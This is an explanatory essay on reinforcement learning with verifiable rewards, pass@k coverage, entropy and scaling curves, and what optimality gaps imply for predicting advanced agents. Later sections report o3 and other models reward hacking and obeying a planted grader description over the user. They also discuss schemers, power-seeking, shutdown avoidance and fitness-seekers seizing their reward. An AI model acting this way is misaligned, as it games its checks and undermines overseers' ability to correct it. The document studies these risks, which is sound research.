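Without pretraining, a model trained with RLVR would almost never receive a reward. If it picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would write a particular 300-token solution once in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ attempts. Pretraining can make a model reliable enough to get each token right 99% of the time, and it would then write the solution about once in 20 attempts, as with the imagined 300-action glitch. AlphaStar's imitation of human games served the same purpose in StarCraft II.

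Pretraining helps only with solutions that the base model already writes occasionally. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all the answers in a group of eight are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports that 43% of groups contain no correct answer at a success rate of 10%, rising to 92.3% at 1% and 98.4% at 0.2%.

### Pass@k

To find out which problems a model can solve at all, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. For a single problem with success rate p, it is

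1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In an invented test with two problems, the base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 26% | 51% | 93% |
| Trained | 47.5% | 50% | 50% |

Training has nearly doubled the score for a single try, but the base model is ahead from the fourth try onwards.

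RLVR's reward corresponds to pass@1, so a fall in pass@100 doesn't lower the model's return, but it still matters for the optimality gap. An optimal policy would solve both problems on the first try, and training could have reinforced the base model's occasional correct answers to B. Once training has driven the probability of those answers to zero, the model has no successes on B to learn from.

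### Base models with many tries

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems that combine text with images. The starting models were base models for mathematics, but those for the other two areas already had some training in following instructions. The trained versions did better with one try, but the starting models overtook them as the number of tries, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

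In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. On the competition test AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

With enough tries, a model can also reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. Guessing is much less likely to work in programming, where code has to pass every test, and the curves looked the same there.

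Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. These were among the base model's most likely answers, which suggests that training had selected from answers the base model could already produce, but they checked this on only two problems.

They then compared six training algorithms by how far each one's pass@1 fell below the base model's pass@256. On test problems similar to the training ones, the shortfall was 42.6 to 43.9 points for all six. This resembles Berseth's comparison of Atari agents with their own best episodes and has a similar weakness. Some of the base model's successes in 256 tries are lucky, and a model can't learn to repeat a lucky guess on a problem it never trained on. Still, the base model could sometimes solve a large share of the problems that none of the algorithms trained it to solve reliably.

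By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, that is, on the written solutions of a stronger model, beat its base model at every k. The two have essentially the same network with different weight values, so the limit that Yue and colleagues found for reinforcement learning can't be the architecture's ceiling.

### Longer training

Liu and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they argue that earlier experiments covered too few kinds of task and stopped before real exploration could begin.

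*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL, which trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor). To keep the long run stable, ProRL penalised the policy for drifting too far, reset it from time to time and controlled its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. The model found solution strategies that its base model had not shown.

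Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could eventually make a model surpass its base model. Longer training doesn't guarantee this, because some of the long runs in later studies steadily lost coverage.

### Why training loses rare answers

Zhou argues that the training objective isn't to blame for the loss. Suppose the model maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If it could average over every possible answer, a success rate of p would become

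p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. With β = 5, a success rate of 1% would rise to 60%. In practice the model sees only a handful of answers per problem, and on a hard problem they are usually all wrong. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same weights and make the model more certain of its usual approach. By the time a correct answer to the hard problem might have turned up, its probability may have fallen too far. The bandit agents that locked in to the worse arm failed in much the same way.

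To test this explanation, Zhou trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B with an extra rule. If all eight of the base model's answers to a problem were wrong, training ignored the reward for that problem and kept the policy close to the base model instead. Over three runs, this raised both pass@1 and pass@256 above ordinary GRPO's. Models trained with ordinary GRPO had lost the ability to solve some problems that the base model solved rarely, but usually at least once in 256 tries. Zhou claims only that the rule preserves solutions the base model already has, not that it finds new ones.

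*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. Raising the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, from 23% to 40%. Raising it from 12.5% to 100% adds almost nothing, because a model that succeeds in one of eight attempts on average is already almost certain to succeed within 256. So once a problem has produced a correct answer in a group of eight attempts, further training on it does little for pass@256 and may make rare answers to other problems less likely.

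In the main run, a maths version of Qwen2.5-7B went through the same training problems 20 times. Between the fifth round and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. A fall in pass@256 can therefore hide real gains. Because success within 256 tries depends partly on luck, some problems will switch from unsolved to solved, and others from solved to unsolved, even if the model doesn't change.

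Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where every answer in the sampled group was wrong, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. GRPO would provide no training signal from such groups, so they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 and didn't subtract the group's mean. Training then lowers the probability of the wrong answers, which raises the total probability of all other answers. Their full method, BBG, weights each problem by how much it can still add to pass@k.

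| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| BBG | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain over the base model is three problems. On a single try, which is what the reward measures, BBG also scores slightly lower than GRPO.

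Zhou does not apply the reward to the hardest problems, while Chen and colleagues train almost entirely on them. Both remedies improve pass@256 over ordinary training, which makes it less likely that RLVR has to narrow what a model can do.

Cai and colleagues sorted problems by how many tries a model needed, showed it a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, and then ran GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models and three maths benchmarks, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points from its starting level, compared with a 0.5-point fall under ordinary RLVR. The few examples apparently helped the model produce enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to build on. But the missing ideas came from the stronger model, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have found them on its own.

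### New strategies or old ones?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that coverage rose on some tasks and fell on others. They trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on 48,000 maths problems, then tested them with up to 1,024 tries per problem. On most maths benchmarks, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On BoxNet, which the Qwen base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, but its pass@1 fell.

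They also sorted the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions by strategy, using 16 answers per question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of 16 answers.

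Sixteen answers are too few to show that a strategy is new. If the base model used a strategy in 5% of its answers, 44% of 16-answer sets would not contain it. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, shifting probability between existing strategies can either widen or narrow coverage. A higher pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that training created a strategy.

The difference between creating an ability and strengthening one may also be less clear than the dispute suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model can reach new solutions by getting better at steps it already performs. If a proof takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 70,000 attempts and has a 0.4% chance of succeeding within 256. If practice on easier problems raises its reliability to 95% a step, it completes the proof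 about once in 13 attempts, without having learned any new steps.

Some of the most recent evidence supports the sceptical view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the internals of trained models and concludes that RLVR changes the answers they give but leaves their internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. The survey takes the middle position that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but may unlock new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

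### Trading variety for reward

Researchers have also tried to predict how far a training run will get. One approach uses the policy's entropy. For a single token, entropy is

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over all the tokens the model might write next. It is 0 if the model is certain and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. Exp(H) can be read as the number of options the model is effectively choosing between, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

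Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on maths and programming. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, while scores rose and then stalled. On average, 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. They found that the score R on test problems followed

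R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. Because exp(0) = 1, the score can't rise above b − a. With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the score is 0.33 when H = 1, 0.44 when H = 0.5, and 0.50 when the entropy has run out.

For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and used it to predict the next 200. The typical error in the final score was 0.5 points in maths and 1.9 in programming. Three algorithms that calculate advantages differently gave the same curve.

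Entropy falls because most successes come from tokens that were already likely. When such a token gets a high advantage, the update makes the policy more certain. A high advantage for a rare token has the opposite effect, but this happens less often. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that models whose entropy collapses further also become worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

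The formula describes runs without any intervention to keep entropy up. Cui and colleagues also tested two methods that keep it up by restraining updates to the tokens that reduce entropy most. verl's *Recipe*, part of the documentation for the software they used, reports that the better method raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8% to 52.2% and its AIME 2024 score from 21.8% to 36.8%. Cui and colleagues conclude that the ceiling isn't an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning, and they don't consider their formula universal.

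Low entropy doesn't explain all the lost coverage either. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's choices more random until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Predicting a run from its early stages

Khatri and colleagues fitted scores to the amount of computing power instead. After more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, they settled on an S-shaped curve,

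R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the share of correct answers after C GPU-hours of training. R₀ is the starting score, A is the curve's asymptote, C_mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The score comes from 1,000 problems held out from the training set, so it should be close to the average reward on the kind of problem the model trained on.

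For their longest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the fit gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. Assuming R₀ = 0.30 and C_mid = 5,000 for illustration, the curve gives these scores:

| GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.381 |
| 5,000 | 0.473 |
| 10,000 | 0.564 |
| 20,000 | 0.615 |
| 100,000 | 0.643 |

The last 80,000 GPU-hours add less than 3 points. In the real run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000 GPU-hours.

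Some changes to the training method moved the asymptote and others mainly changed how fast the model approached it.

| Change | Effect in Khatri and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|
| A different loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher asymptote |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Asymptote up from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher asymptote, slower start |
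| Larger batches | Higher asymptote, slower start |
| A much larger model | Much higher asymptote |
| Generating new answers without waiting for each update to finish | Much faster, nearly the same asymptote |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | Little difference |
| 8 to 32 answers per problem, with the same total | Almost none |

The result for advantages agrees with Cui and colleagues' entropy curves.

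A choice that raises the asymptote of a weak method may do little to raise that of a strong one. When the team combined its best choices into one method and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached about the same asymptote and differed mainly in speed. Going back to the old loss function, for instance, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. In this combination, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but it still helped a larger one.

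None of these asymptotes is the highest score the architecture could reach. Changing the loss function raised the asymptote without changing the size of the network, so the training method must have limited the lower one. The maximum possible score is 1, far above 0.645, but the curve doesn't show how much closer to 1 this network could get with better training.

The estimated asymptote also depends on which curve researchers fit, and a run that has not yet begun to flatten gives little evidence of where it will level off. When Khatri and colleagues fitted another common formula, a power law, to the same stretch of the long run, it predicted an eventual score of 1.0, but the run levelled off near 0.65. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with one that keeps rising by the same amount each time the computing power doubles. The two were hard to tell apart over the first 200 steps.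 When training continued to step 350, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the ever-rising curve, while the one trained on maths and programming levelled off.

### Tricks that capable models find

Pretraining also changes which tricks a model can find. The Q\*bert network had to jump around until it triggered an unknown bug. A language model with access to the program that scores its work can look for flaws by reading the code.

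*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, describes tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, which consists of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

METR suggests that o3 hacked more often on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to get around and may have drawn the model's attention to that possibility. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and different software connected the model to them.

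METR detected no hack in about 70% of o3's runs on RE-Bench and more than 99% of its runs on HCAST. METR may have missed some hacks, and some tasks may have had no flaw to exploit, so the share of available tricks that o3 left unused is unknown. A model may also see a trick and not use it, because its training discouraged cheating or because it can earn the score honestly. But o3 hacked one task in every run, so it can exploit some flaws reliably.

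In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through additional training documents, and then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in developing its own models. The model learned to cheat on these tasks. A model that has read about a trick may try it often enough for the reward to reinforce it, whereas an agent starting from random weights might never try it. AlphaStar had no comparable way to learn about the imagined 300-action glitch.

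This makes language models better at finding high-scoring tricks, but not optimal. o3's hacks happened in tests run after its training, so the hacking rates don't measure how much reward it earned or missed during training.

### Scores in late 2026

The disputed experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, except for Khatri and colleagues' larger model, which had somewhat more. The strongest models of late 2026 do far better. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by September. He had predicted 32% by the end of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a new model, reports a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest level, while Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, reports 97.6%.

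Such scores leave almost no room for improvement on that benchmark. They don't settle the dispute about coverage, because they don't measure how often the same model would have solved the problems before reinforcement learning. OpenAI credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning for the model's abilities.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work and found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its staff on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against the staff standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their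 first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings.

A program can check the answers to FrontierMath problems, as it can for the tasks in RLVR. Much of Epoch's work needs a person to judge it, so it is harder to turn into a reward. That may explain part of the contrast, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

Neither figure measures training reward, so we can't infer the size of a model's optimality gap from either. A model could earn nearly all the reward available in training and still do poor research for Epoch if its training included nothing similar. It could also score 94% on FrontierMath while missing a large share of the reward on harder training problems.

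## What the gap implies for predicting advanced agents

People who try to predict what advanced AI systems will do often work out which behaviour would earn the most reward and use that as a rough prediction. They reason that training selects for reward, so a well-trained agent should act like a reward maximiser. The gaps measured in games and benchmarks may undermine this method, depending on what it assumes about the agent.

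### Earning reward and aiming at it

An agent with an optimality gap of zero earns the maximum reward, but it may not aim at reward, which would mean choosing actions because it expects them to bring reward. An agent that does aim at reward may still earn less than the maximum. People often confuse these two properties.

The CoinRun agent earned nearly all the available reward in training, but it was heading for the right-hand end of the level, not for the coin or for reward itself.

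An agent can also aim at reward and fail to earn it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) show a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 responding to a request for an odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader, the process that scores a model's answers, that rewarded even numbers. The model ignored the user and answered 4. If the real grader had checked for an odd number, the model would have earned no reward. They note that such a model can be wrong about what its grader rewards, and that the written reasoning of current models suggests this happens in practice.

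An optimality gap is therefore direct evidence of how much reward an agent gets, but only indirect evidence of its goal. Leela could be trying to win even though it makes mistakes in four-piece endings, and an agent with a perfect score in Pong could have a goal other than scoring points.

### The argument under LawrenceC's post

The reader who started the exchange argued that training produces agents that maximise something close to the reward, such as "go right" in CoinRun. But the reader thought an agent would definitely behave as a reward maximiser in the situations it had trained on.

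Turner agreed that a trained agent will probably collect more reward in new situations than a random network would, but thought this too weak to predict much. His argument against the stronger claim goes roughly as follows:

1. If training selects for reward maximisers, agents should maximise reward at least in their training episodes.
2. They don't. Agents die in video games, miss expert tricks, and presumably miss exploits that are hard to find.
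3. Training updates a network on what earlier versions of the policy did, so it can't select for behaviour that never occurred.
4. A defender can add conditions, such as "given the data the agent saw" or "if the task is easy enough".
5. With enough conditions, the hypothesis no longer predicts that agents maximise reward in training.

The thread contained no measurements for the second step, but the chess, Go and Atari results provide them. These results also let us check what remains of the hypothesis after each correction.

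| Condition added | What the hypothesis then predicts | A case that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Data seen | The agent makes full use of what it has tried | Berseth's agents had best episodes two to three times as good as their policies, partly through luck |
| Exploration | The agent finds the best behaviour its exploration can reach | Evolution strategies found an unknown bug in Q\*bert, but most Seaquest runs never learned to surface for air |
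| Limits of the network | The agent plays as well as its network can | Ordinary self-play never produced a perfect game of 10×11 Chomp, though the same network could play one |
| Skill ceiling | The agent reaches the maximum in easy tasks | Some agents score a perfect 21 in Pong, while Leela's network errs even in four-piece endings |

Berseth's agents and the Chomp agent fell short of even the weaker predictions. The exploration condition is hard to test because the only way to learn what exploration can reach is usually to run it.

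A condition can also make the hypothesis more useful, however. Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon, for example, usually predicted whether an algorithm would find an optimal policy, and so where agents would maximise reward. But they calculated it from complete tables of small tasks, and nobody has such tables for the tasks that advanced agents will face.

### Very capable without being optimal

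In a footnote, Turner considered the objection that DQN was simply a poor algorithm. He asked why anyone should expect artificial general intelligence to get the maximum training reward, instead of "squeaking by with a decent amount and still ending up very smart".

So far, deep reinforcement learning agents have typically done well enough to succeed without coming close to the best possible performance. AlphaStar and KataGo both became very capable this way, and nothing in their results suggests a level of capability at which the remaining gap has to close.

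The maximiser model can still be useful when an agent falls short of the maximum. Someone who treats KataGo as a perfect player will correctly predict that it beats them in an ordinary game, but the same assumption fails badly when the opponent knows the ring attack. The model's accuracy depends on which reward the agent misses, and that can't be seen from a total such as "95% of the maximum". The missing 5% might come from small random slips, which hardly affect a forecast of what the agent will try to do. It might also come from a whole strategy that the agent never discovered, in which case a forecast that it will use that strategy would be wrong every time.

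### "Reward is not the optimization target"

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner had already made the broader prediction that deep reinforcement learning agents would not come to value reward for its own sake as their main goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. This definition concerns the agent's choices, so a reward optimizer need not explicitly represent reward.

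This is because reward changes the network during training so that some actions become more likely in some situations. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", since "reward" sounds like something the agent must want.

In his example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin, and each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to put it there. Later the AI learns how the button works. If it pressed the button itself, training would make it more inclined to press buttons and less inclined to put away trash, so an AI that by then cares about putting away trash has a reason not to press it.

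Turner responds to the selection argument by saying that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. He also points to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but didn't produce humans who mainly care about that.

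CoinRun fits this account well but also shows the account's limits, because moving the coin in just a few training levels made the agent much better at finding it. LawrenceC's post similarly argues that as developers train AI on more kinds of tasks, fewer cues will accompany reward in all of them, while reward itself will still be present in every task.

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. He also says in the essay that he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Even in 2022 he didn't rule out reward-seeking. In the thread, he gave a probability of about 2–5% that agents would base their decisions mainly on something very close to reward, and about 60% that they would care about it at least somewhat for its own sake.

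### Does gradient descent favour agents that pursue reward?

A commenter on the essay, apparently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, accepts that gradient descent doesn't find optimal policies but disputes that this changes the conclusion. He argues that once a system understands the world well, "do what I expect to be rewarded" will tend to earn more reward than "try to complete the task", because real reward signals are imperfect and the two policies sometimes differ. Gradient descent should therefore favour the first policy over time. He regards the higher reward as a strong initial reason to expect this, though not proof.

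The game results are mixed. The CoinRun agent responded to a very small difference in return, while agents in Nim and in Berseth's experiments failed to adopt much better behaviour even when their own data contained examples of it. But none of these agents knew it was in training, so these results hardly test a claim about systems that understand their situation, as language models can.

Turner replied that an agent can influence which experiences it learns from. Suppose training has given an agent a taste for raspberries, worth 1 point each, and a maze now contains a blueberry worth 100. An agent that can foresee the effects of training might avoid the maze, because eating the blueberry would train it to pursue blueberries, and it would then get fewer raspberries. If it stays out of the maze, its training data will include no blueberries, so training can't make it pursue them.

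Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict its own updates would also predict the 100 points and go for them. The commenter bet that EfficientZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, would take the blueberry. That depends on what the agent is planning to achieve, which the two sides disagree about.

Turner has since moved closer to Christiano's view. In 2025 he wrote that he considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't turn a system into a reward optimizer.

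### Does search correct the errors?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems like AlphaZero do optimise reward, because they search. With enough search, a program reaches the end of the game, and real results replace the network's mistaken estimates. The network only stores the results of search in a form that is quick to use. Gwern points out that such programs will readily give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, so they evidently optimise for winning and not for a correlate of it.

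Turner answered that AlphaZero mostly searches over its network's estimates and only occasionally over real results. He would accept Gwern's description for a system that got most of its strength from searching directly on reward.

Leela's endgames support Gwern's view, since searching longer removed most of its remaining mistakes. KataGo also appears to optimise only for the result, since it doesn't favour winning by a lot over winning by half a point.

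The convergence can be extremely slow, though. KataGo lost most games to the ring attack even with very deep searches, and millions of simulations barely explored some of the winning moves in seven-heap Nim. These programs would eventually correct their errors if they could search the whole game, but for chess and Go that would take far more computing power than anyone has.

Gwern's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what these systems aim at than about how well they play.

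### Developers who keep looking for more reward

Another reply, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that researchers are the ones who pursue reward. They design methods to produce high-scoring policies, and when a method falls short they look for a better one. Langosco and colleagues only needed an agent good enough to study, so the post guesses that Dreamer, a method built for high performance, would produce a better cheese-finder than theirs.

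Atari's history fits this description, since LBC beat far more human world records than earlier agents had, although the rules differed. Language models also did far better on FrontierMath than Todd had predicted. A forecast that treated each method's gap as lasting would have done badly in both cases.

However, developers can only work on the gaps they notice, and KataGo's trouble with rings apparently went unnoticed until an adversary exploited it. Developers also don't always want the highest possible score. As a commenter under LawrenceC's post observed, programmers don't want reward hacking, so they will try to design training that doesn't find the highest-scoring behaviour when it is a cheat.

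### What theorems about optimal policies prove

Optimal policies are useful in theory because mathematicians can prove things about them without knowing how anyone trained the agent. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used them to study whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, which they define as the ability to achieve many different goals. The power of a state s is

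POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in s, V\*(s) is the expected return from s under an optimal policy, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 0.9.

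The theorems about behaviour rely on counting the reward functions that favour each option. Suppose a Pac-Man game can end in three ways: the player dies, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Dying is best in two of them, and staying alive is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues extend this to environments in which one action leads to a copy of all the options another action offers, plus others. For most reward functions, it is then optimal to keep the larger set of options open. When agents maximise their average reward over unlimited time, this often means avoiding shutdown.

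"Most" here means most of the ways to rearrange a reward function's values among the states, with each arrangement counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that developers don't choose reward functions at random. Their theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. They conceded that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but expected their main conclusions to carry over.

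### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends a result to policies that fall short of the optimum by at most a small amount ε. In the example above, having two choices gives a power of 2/3 and having one gives 1/2, so the state with two choices still gives more power as long as the agent loses less than 1/6 there through imperfect play. The extension covers agents with small gaps, but it offers little help with Berseth's Atari agents, whose gaps were large, or with the many tasks where nobody knows the size of the gap.

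Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a result that doesn't require near-optimal play. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if every setting that leads to death can be rearranged into one that leads to survival. If each setting that leads to death has n such rearrangements, and no two of these settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

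Many unintelligent procedures qualify. One of the paper's examples is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses death doesn't qualify, because changing its setting has no effect on what it chooses.

Poor exploration can make a trained agent unresponsive to changes in its rewards. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, so moving treasure between rooms it never reached would probably not change how it played. Turner and Tadepalli argue that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve. Go-Explore's much higher score in the same game suggests how, since an agent that reaches more rooms can respond to rewards in more places.

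Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), apply the idea to an agent that meets a new situation after training. They assume the agent has learned a goal consistent with the rewards it saw and can now either accept or avoid shutdown. Because neither outcome occurred in training, many goals fit the training data equally well.

Suppose a goal gives 1 point for shutdown and none for some state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the two values doesn't change any training reward, but it lets the agent collect the point repeatedly. If the agent can do so at every step and γ is 0.9, the total is worth 10 points, so it avoids shutdown. Making the same swap in a goal that favours avoiding shutdown seldom makes the agent prefer shutdown, because it can be shut down only once. More of the goals that fit the training data therefore favour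 avoiding shutdown than favour shutdown.

Concluding that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown also requires assuming that training doesn't strongly favour the other goals. Turner later doubted this kind of step. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he mistakenly thought of agents as reward maximisers. He called both of his papers irrelevant counting arguments.

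The essay quotes an analogy by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. When a network is trained on examples of four-digit addition, an enormous number of functions could fit those examples. Almost all of them give wrong answers to new sums, so someone who only counted functions would expect the network to fail on new sums. In practice, networks learn to add. Gradient descent is much more likely to find some functions than others, and a simple count treats them all as equally likely.

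Turner makes the same criticism of the argument that training will probably produce schemers, AI systems that behave well in training so they can pursue other goals later. He quotes the report *Scheming AIs*, in which AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that many different goals could motivate a schemer, whereas other systems need fairly specific goals to earn high reward. Turner's essay doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train to act as agents. When a commenter asked about very long reinforcement learning on varied tasks, Turner agreed that it could be a very bad idea.

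The theorems are still valid, and they show that power-seeking doesn't depend on perfect play. But we can't use them to calculate the probability that a particular training run produces a power-seeking agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many situations no option clearly gives more power than the others, so the tendency to seek power predicts nothing there. It becomes more informative when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

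### How much room training leaves

Carlsmith uses "slack" for the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. When there is little slack, we have good reason not to expect a kind of agent that would earn less reward, but that reason weakens as slack increases.

Slack varies even within one agent. KataGo's training left little room for bad moves in common positions but a lot for misjudging rings of stones, because those mistakes rarely affected its self-play results. The average gap is therefore a poor guide to how closely training controls rare behaviour, such as what an agent does when it has a chance to disable its oversight.

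Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 to reason about an agent's motives without assuming that the agent must want reward. The model starts from cognitive patterns, the reasoning inside an AI that drives its actions. A pattern is most likely to influence the AI after its release if the actions it leads to in training cause training to keep the pattern.

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post by an AI safety organisation, three kinds of motive can produce the behaviour that training favours most:

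- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that leads closely to selection, such as reward.
- Schemers want selection because it will help them achieve a different long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together produce highly rewarded behaviour, such as flattering users and writing code that passes only the known tests.

A fitness-seeker, a kludge and a schemer could all earn the same reward and then act very differently after release. A fitness-seeker might try to seize control of its reward, while a kludge would be less likely to pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training. A schemer could wait until it had enough influence to take power.

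Even fitness-seekers differ in their goals. One might pursue reward for the whole episode, another only the return that follows its current action, and a third might give up reward to stay in use. When a language model receives a single reward at the end of an episode, the first two goals lead to the same behavior.

Redwood Research suggests that training might favour fitness-seekers over schemers because a schemer needs an extra step of reasoning about why to seek reward. If that step has no other use during training, it may gradually disappear.

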